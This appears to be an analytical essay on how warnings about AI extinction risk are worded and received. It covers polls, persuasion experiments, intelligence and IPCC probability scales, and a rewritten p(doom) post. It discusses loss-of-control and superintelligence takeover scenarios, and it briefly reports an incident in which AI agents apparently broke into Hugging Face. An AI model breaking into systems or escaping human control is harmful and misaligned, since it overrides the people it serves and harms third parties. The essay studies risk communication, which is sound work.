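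Resilience mainly reduces L, while most of the other proposals try to reduce p, so resilience requires the least agreement about AI risk of any policy here. A person can support it while believing that nobody can halt AI development, that some systems will escape control, or that talk of extinction is absurd. Much of it also passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because epidemics and cyberattacks happen even without AI. It is well suited to the smaller disasters that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered more likely than not by 2050.

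Resilience is weakest against the danger that Hubinger described. Spare hospital beds help people survive a disaster that ends, but a superintelligence trying to eliminate people could keep attacking the survivors. For that harm, r may be close to zero. If institutions change slowly, as the argument about pace holds, people may have longer to prepare for AI, but hospitals, power companies and governments will be just as slow to become resilient.

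Governments can pursue both resilience and regulation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes a framework, published by Anthropic in June 2026, that combined duties for developers with investment in society's ability to withstand biological and other threats. Amodei modeled the developers' duties on the American aviation regulator, so AI models, like aircraft, would have to pass an inspection before anyone could use them. Resilience measures such as hospitals can't stop a dangerous model from being built, but they could reduce the harm if inspectors miss one.

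## What audiences hear and how they respond

The best way to learn how people respond to each of the three claims would be to give several groups the same warning about AI, changing one claim each time, but nobody appears to have done this. Researchers have instead varied a warning's tone, topic, argument or example, and each of those changes can affect several beliefs at once. Their studies provide fairly good evidence about what makes people worry and what makes them want action, but can seldom show which claim caused the response.

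### What Americans already believed

Many of Coxon's readers already thought AI might destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a survey YouGov ran for Yahoo News in October 2025. The table shows it alongside two later polls, from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

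| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% said somewhat or very likely |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to become so advanced that humans can't control it? | 63% said somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, May and June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% said it was likely |
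| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% said very or somewhat concerned |

The questions differ too much for these results to show a trend. Quinnipiac's is the easiest to agree with because it asks about concern rather than probability. "Could potentially threaten" claims only that a threat is possible, so a person who put the chance at 1% could honestly answer "very concerned". "Somewhat likely" is also vague, and some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean something short of extinction.

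The two Yahoo News results are easier to compare. At least a tenth of respondents thought people were likely to lose control of AI but didn't think AI was likely to destroy humanity, so some people distinguish between the two outcomes.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. So someone who hears that "AI could kill all humans" may picture a terrorist or a hostile government, although Hubinger was worried about superintelligence.

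### How far a warning changes people's estimates

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people online in 2024, all American except for 1,500 in Britain, and divided them among three experiments. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

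The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Both effects are small, and the evidence was weaker when the third experiment used a ten-point scale.

Hoes and Gilardi came closest to measuring the claims separately. They asked about AI's capability to cause each outcome, the likelihood of the outcome within ten years, and its impact if it happened. Capability resembles the possibility claim, while likelihood and impact are the two parts of the magnitude claim. But for capability, they asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" the problem, which combines "can" and "will". Everyone in a group also read the same mixture of claims, so the study separated the claims only in the answers. None of the three questions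 was about whether people could prevent the outcome.

Participants thought existential risks were less likely than present harms but rated their impact about the same. A ten-point scale probably can't capture how much worse extinction would be than biased software or job losses, because someone who gives job losses an 8 has only two points left for extinction. Still, a speaker who calls an unlikely event a large risk because it would be so severe shouldn't assume that listeners are multiplying probability by severity.

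In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. People estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments and answered again. In the main poll, 65% gave the same answer, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

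Even that small rise is hard to interpret. One of the eleven was a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates. In the first poll, Grace listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Estimates tended to rise once she removed the counterarguments. Only 40 people took part in that comparison, but if the effect is real, a warning quoted next to a sceptic's reply could leave readers less worried than before.

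The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, which is awkward for campaigners who rely on it. It told people that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, with 5% as the example. A commenter on the post suggested that this number had pulled people down, since their first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. About half of Grace's respondents had thus started above the 10% that made Hubinger's post famous, although his figure covered only the next decade. A number that alarms specialists may reassure part of the public. (People also gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number, so none of these figures is very firm.)

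A longer and more personal appeal had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a talk that Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most didn't change their answers, while 29 raised them and 6 lowered them.

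People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, though two people are too few to show a pattern.

Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves, and their audience had chosen to attend. The study had no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted, even in an anonymous survey. The survey also asked them to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers were conditional estimates. Someone who answered 70% after the talk might also have thought there was a 50% chance that governments would step in and cut the risk to 10%, which would make their overall p(doom) 40%.

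*FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, reports a similarly conditional finding. Half of the Americans surveyed thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards".

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Six days after Coxon's post, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centres and AI weapons. Hoes and Gilardi had already tested one version of this complaint, examining whether people who read about extinction become less concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses.

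Headlines about existential risk mostly didn't distract people from AI's present harms. In the first experiment, they slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms. In the second, they seemed to lower the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but this result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment had 4,800 participants and found no such effect. Participants saw only five headlines, once, so months of coverage might have a different effect, but a strong distraction effect would probably have appeared.

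The complaint is also about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A committee with time for one hearing has to choose a single topic, even if voters can worry about two at once.

### Everyday harms and a real incident

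Campaigners have more use for a comparison of which topics would make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last, behind those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

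Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk isn't an effective theme for engaging the public, but their method supports only a weaker claim. Forced choices show which message people prefer, so a message can rank last and still persuade most of its readers. Participants also predicted their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or contacted a politician. Each theme had only three messages, so its average could depend heavily on the wording of one. A single badly received message lowered the average for mental health. According to the abstract, extinction did worst in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

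Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their difficulty with dangers they have never experienced, but they didn't test these explanations. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* gives some support to the last one. It reports an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which every story about AI risk increased concern. Stories about individual victims increased it more than statistics did, apparently because readers found them more vivid, but a warning that everyone will die has no individual victim to describe.

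The research firm Engagious held focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in late July 2026 and again in August, with participants turning a dial to show their reactions to scripts. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The threat that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed real to them.

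It makes sense that an incident would persuade people whom executives could not. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but people can accept that OpenAI's agents broke into another company without trusting Altman. However, Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The August version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Engagious does not report the number of participants or the size of the effect, so its conclusion is promising but needs to be tested in a proper experiment.

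Participants may have thought the attack proved more than it did. Engagious reports that the story reminded them of *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so some may have drawn on films to imagine how the story would end.

Engagious found in July that participants who worried about catastrophe and those who didn't both supported six policies, including government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Campaigners therefore may not need to persuade people about extinction to gain support for safety rules. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

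Coxon's post benefited from coming after all this. Lichtenberg notes that opinion on data centres had turned against the industry in February and March 2026, and that by September 77% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates. The everyday concerns that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend may have prepared people to listen to a warning about extinction. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. The post's 150 million views show that a warning about extinction can get attention, but they don't show that it changed many minds. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

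### Fear, and the complaint that Coxon offered no remedy

Many people who write about persuasion believe that fear works only if the audience also hears what to do. A student tested a similar idea on 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One article covered only the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. A fourth group served as a control.

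The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful one, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. People were more supportive if they felt afraid or thought regulation would work. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was highest after the frightening article, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive. Perhaps a pause seems unnecessary to someone who has just read that experts are making progress.

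Frightening people without offering a remedy didn't put them off regulation, at least for the few minutes the survey lasted. That agrees with research outside AI. In 2015, Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed experiments on frightening messages, many of them about health, and found no circumstances in which the messages backfired, though they worked better when they included something effective to do. The Oxford experiment is limited because the student wrote all the articles, used only one for each tone, and later admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The hopeful article also probably changed readers' beliefs about both the size of the risk and people's power to reduce it.

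Critics of Coxon's post thought it raised fear without offering a remedy. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quoted a message from a friend who covers arts and culture for a local news outlet: "any thoughts on the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it?" Forlini complained that Coxon named no projects to shut down, no leaders who should resign and no new legislation, and thought he was more likely to create anxiety than change.

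This isn't entirely fair, since Coxon did name some measures, but he appealed mainly to researchers in the laboratories. A remedy has to work, and the listener has to be able to help bring it about. Coxon's may have worked, but most of his readers couldn't help with it, since an arts reporter, for example, can't refuse to start a training run. People on social media suggested something they could do themselves, telling one another to call their legislators.

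Forlini also criticized the post for its lack of evidence. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Coxon needed such evidence to show that the companies were acting irresponsibly, but much less to report that people building AI think it could kill everyone, especially once Hubinger had confirmed this under his own name. Forlini still saw value in the post because it might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

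Politicians reacted quickly even without a detailed remedy. According to Lichtenberg, within about two days Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development.

### Evidence on fatalism

The worry about saying that humanity could not stop AI harm is that people who believe it will give up. The best evidence for this is The Argument's poll, in which 27% of voters thought extinction likely but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves roughly 2% who thought extinction likely and named AI. People who expected extinction were hardly more likely to name AI (about 7%) than everyone else (about 5%), although rounding makes these figures rough.

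The Argument's title says these voters "don't care", which goes beyond the result. Someone who cares about AI risk may still find an ill parent and a rent increase more pressing. The title also says they think AI "could" end humanity, but the question was whether extinction was likely. Fatalism would explain the result, but so would a belief that the danger is decades away, or a habit of saying "likely" without much thought. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives.

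Craig Oliver gave a more personal account in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?* (2026). He thought that some threats are so big that people act as if they weren't there, and asked, "What can we do?" As he travelled around London, he saw people reading books, not panicking. Their calm could reflect despair, but it could also reflect disbelief or a sensible view that panicking would achieve nothing.

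Other polls make widespread fatalism look unlikely. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, so at least 59% must both support the standards and be concerned about human survival. Thirty percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A strict fatalist would see no point in these measures, though people may want safety standards for reasons unrelated to extinction.

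*CBS News poll finds most doubt government will ensure AI used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of American adults doubted in May that their government would act. This is pessimism about what politicians will choose to do, and it could lead people to give up or to vote for someone else.

People who reject warnings about AI rarely seem to do so out of fatalism. In 2023, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reported a survey of 1,101 Americans' opinions of the one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into one or more categories each.

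| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |

The belief that nothing can be done wasn't among the common reasons for disagreeing. One person wrote that "it is inevitable whatever AI becomes", but was complaining that people dwell on doom and ignore AI's advantages. Nearly 9% expected people to stay in control, the opposite of the unstoppability claim. Some of the 36% objected only to the comparison with nuclear war, so they may have rejected the statement even though they thought the risk from AI was large. The sample wasn't representative, the answers are now three years old, and people don't always know why they disagree. Fatalists might also have agreed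 with the statement on principle, and Rethink Priorities didn't analyse comments from people who agreed.

The Harvard audience's responses are a small piece of evidence in the same direction. As its estimates of the risk rose, the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. This suggests that belief in a large risk and support for action can grow together. But none of these experiments isolated the message that nobody can stop AI, so they don't show that telling people this is harmless.

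An experiment could separate the effects of the three claims. Two groups would read that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. One would also read that governments could prevent this, and the other that nobody could. If the group told that nobody could prevent it were less willing to contact a legislator, while both groups still believed the 10% figure, the unstoppability claim would be responsible. Two more groups could read the same statements with 1% in place of 10%, to test the magnitude claim, and a fifth could read only that AI "could" kill everyone. Researchers would need to ask all five groups what probability they had in mind, especially the group that saw no number.

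## Ways to make clear which claim is meant

American intelligence officers ran into the same problem in 1951, when they were assessing whether the Soviet Union's allies would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent helped write an official estimate that called an attack that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalled answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

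Kent then asked his colleagues what probability they had in mind when they approved the wording with him. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, even though they had gone over the estimate together.

Kent decided that "possible" should never take a modifier such as "serious" or "distinct". He wanted to reserve it, along with "could", "may" and "might", for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. Under this rule, someone who writes "AI could kill all humans" is only asking people to plan for the possibility. Anyone who has an estimate should give it, as Hubinger did in his next sentence. Kent also noticed that "could" sometimes describes an ability, as when analysts wrote that the Soviets could develop a certain radar. Warnings about AI have the same ambiguity, since a system might be able to kill everyone and still be very unlikely to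 do it.

### Fixed scales in intelligence and climate science

Kent and a colleague drew up a table of five phrases for events whose odds an analyst can estimate. They had started with eleven but found they were making finer distinctions than their evidence supported. Some officers laughed at the table, and others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision. It did not become standard in his time. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about other terms. Kesselman's *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (2008) examined 50 words in estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. Analysts used "will", which leaves no room for doubt, far more than any other.

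American agencies eventually adopted a fixed scale, with seven ranges set out in a 2015 directive. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess climate research for governments, has its own scale.

| Kent, 1964 | US intelligence, since 2015 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
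| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the American scale and "unlikely" on the IPCC's. Kent's table has no phrase for chances between 12% and 20%. If Hubinger's "more than 10%" means something like 15%, putting it into words with either modern scale would make his warning sound reassuring. Kent thought that a 30% chance of something important was highly significant, and that calling it "unlikely" would sound much more negative than the writer intended.

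The IPCC also separates likelihood, the probability of an outcome, from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. A forecaster can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but very low confidence in a 50% chance of war. The IPCC normally uses a likelihood term only when confidence is high or very high. By that standard, nobody could give a likelihood for extinction from AI, so a looser version would suit the subject better. A speaker who says "about 10%, with low confidence" tells listeners both the estimate and how easily new evidence might change it.

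### How lay readers interpret the words

A scale helps only if readers interpret the words as the writers do. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study that collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and estimated the intended probability. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the range printed beside the words each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

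In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Printing the numbers helped in all the languages and doubled the share of correct answers for the most extreme words. But Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that only 40% of people who saw the numbers gave a matching percentage. Budescu suspected that some couldn't entirely suppress their own views about the climate, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for opinions.

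Budescu and other colleagues also tried changing the definitions. They based new ranges on how Americans use the four phrases in daily life, then checked them against the British and Australian answers. About 40% of those answers fitted the new ranges, and 26% fitted the IPCC's. Budescu recommends both changes, and would let authors print a narrower range when the evidence justifies one.

Budescu worried that readers would underestimate risks the IPCC considers very likely. By contrast, readers would probably overestimate the risk of extinction from AI, because most estimates of it are low. If a scientist calls extinction "very unlikely", meaning 2%, people may think of a much higher figure. Printing "2%" beside the words should reduce that error, but many readers already have strong views about AI, and these could affect how they interpret the words, as views about the climate seem to have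 done.

### The wording of the International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent to an IPCC report on AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the assessment, with guidance from more than 100 experts. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The definition therefore includes "nobody could stop it", or something close to it, but the report doesn't claim that loss of control will happen.

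Bengio and colleagues are much vaguer about likelihood. They write that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because it could be so severe. The second group could include both someone who put the chance at 0.5% and someone who put it at 50%. Bengio and colleagues don't give a probability or indicate how many experts hold each view. They call this a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", so their case for taking it seriously rests mainly on severity.

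This is a gap because they also want institutions to respond to risks in proportion to severity and likelihood. They were willing to use numerical forecasts of AI capabilities, so they had no general objection to numbers. Bengio's estimate in 2023 was about 20%, but the assessment doesn't necessarily represent his views.

Bengio and colleagues are much clearer about why the experts disagree. For people to lose control, a system would need the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three. A reader can therefore ask a sceptic which of them is unlikely to occur. The authors also separate the present from the future, stating that current systems lack the abilities required. (They covered evidence published before December 2025, so they could not consider the Hugging Face attack.)

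Bengio was more direct when he spoke for himself at a United Nations event in September 2026. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) quotes him as saying that if capabilities continue to grow "and we don't solve alignment", it is "almost certain" that some AI systems will be smart enough to get through people's defences. This sentence includes an event, two conditions and a probability, but no time period. The event is that such systems will exist, which is a much weaker claim than that humanity will go extinct.

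### Proposals for warnings about AI

Rob Bensinger divides p(doom) into bands, from "AGI risk fractionalists" (below 2%) to "AGI-grim" (above 80%). The bands avoid false precision, since hardly anybody could justify choosing 14% over 12%. But the "AGI-alarmed" band (20 to 80%) is exactly the range that Kent's colleagues had in mind for "serious possibility". Like p(doom) itself, the labels leave unclear which event is meant and over what period. Most of them also describe feelings, and a person in the "AGI-wary" band who sees a 5% chance of extinction may be much more worried than "wary" suggests.

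*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* proposes giving a separate probability of catastrophe for each way society might respond. This best shows whether a speaker thinks people can prevent a catastrophe, but it requires more guesswork. A speaker who can barely justify one number has to produce two or three, and must define each response precisely, because "regulation" could mean an annual report or a worldwide ban. A journalist with room for only one figure will also probably choose the highest.

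Gold's advice to give no number avoids false precision, and it fits Kent's rule for events that nobody can estimate. But a warning without a number has less force, and listeners will supply their own. Kent also found that officials refused to accept that something was impossible to estimate. They replied that the analysts were the experts, and threatened to ask people who knew less. Interviewers who ask researchers for a p(doom) apply much the same pressure.

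Kent's office sometimes gave in and supplied figures, but called them "assumptions for planning" instead of estimates. It once printed a warning in red across its tables in case somebody separated them from the text. Headline writers did separate Hubinger's number from its context. A speaker can make this harder by putting the most important condition in the same sentence as the number.

### Hubinger's warning, rewritten

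A fuller version of Hubinger's post might read:

> I think there is a 10 to 20% chance that AI will kill every human being by September 2036. The danger comes from superintelligence, which AI systems might create by building ever more capable successors, not from today's models. This is my judgement, based on how quickly AI is speeding up AI research and on the lack of any reliable way to align a superintelligence. If companies carry on as they are, I would put the risk at 25%. If governments made them all slow down until independent testers were satisfied, I would put it at 5%. Governments can still do that, and I think they should.

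Several parts of this are invented, and Hubinger might reject them:

| Part | What Hubinger wrote | What the rewrite adds |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The death of all humans | Nothing |
| Period | The next decade | An end date |
| Probability | More than 10% | An invented upper limit of 20% |
| Conditions | None | Invented estimates of 25% and 5% for two responses |
| Basis | A personal view, and the lack of a plan for alignment | The speed of AI research, as an invented reason |
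| Remedy | None | An invented call for governments to slow companies down |

The rewrite says separately that extinction could happen, that the risk is large, and that people could remove most of it. Readers can also check the figures against one another. The overall risk is 10% if the chance that governments act is 75%, and 20% if that chance is 25%. The range therefore reflects doubt about what governments will do. It is still too precise, because it leaves out any doubt about the risk if governments don't act (25%) and if they do (5%).

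The rewrite is about 110 words, more than twice what fits in a standard post on X. It also loses much of what made the original striking, such as Hubinger's endorsement of Coxon and the "we" that included his colleagues. It sounds more like committee testimony, and far fewer people would probably have shared it. Nobody appears to have tested whether readers of such a version would understand the risk better or worry less.

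With more numbers, editors also have more to misquote. "Anthropic researcher sees 25% chance of extinction" would be an easy headline. A shorter version might be quoted more accurately: "Unless governments slow AI companies down, I think there is a 25% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036." It gives the event, the period, the probability and a condition that suggests the remedy. It omits the basis for the estimate, and some readers will assume that slowing down would remove the risk entirely.

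### The case for some vagueness

A group would struggle to agree on a warning this specific. People with very different estimates of the risk signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, which gave no number.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations set up, has 40 members, including scientists from the United States, China and Russia. In July the panel warned that the gap between AI's abilities and people's methods of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Members affirmed broad agreement with the findings but did not have to endorse every point. If they had tried to agree on a probability, they might have published nothing, or only a figure that the least worried member could accept. A text that all these scientists support, even a vague one, may be useful to governments that distrust one another.

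Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, was similarly cautious in its press release, saying that science "cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). This means only that nobody has ruled the harm out. Shein's article *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (2026) includes the point about guarantees, but the headline leaves it out. The headline's "could" is a fair paraphrase, though many readers will take it to mean that the harm is more likely than Bengio's words imply.

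Kent's poets would have defended such language. They thought that someone writing about uncertain human affairs could convey only a general idea, and that many readers wanted nothing more. But in the estimate on Yugoslavia, such language let the analysts who wrote it wrongly believe they had agreed, and it led the officials who relied on it to plan for a much smaller risk than Kent had in mind.

Vagueness does little harm when everyone who signs would support the same action, whatever probability they privately give the risk. People who put it at 3% and people who put it at 80% can both want governments to study the risk or report accidents. Vagueness is much more dangerous when the right action depends on the probability, as it may for a ban or a long pause. A group can reduce the problem by publishing its members' anonymous estimates of the probability of a clearly defined event alongside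 the agreed text. Some members might refuse, and reporters might write only about the disagreement, but readers would at least know how much the members disagreed.
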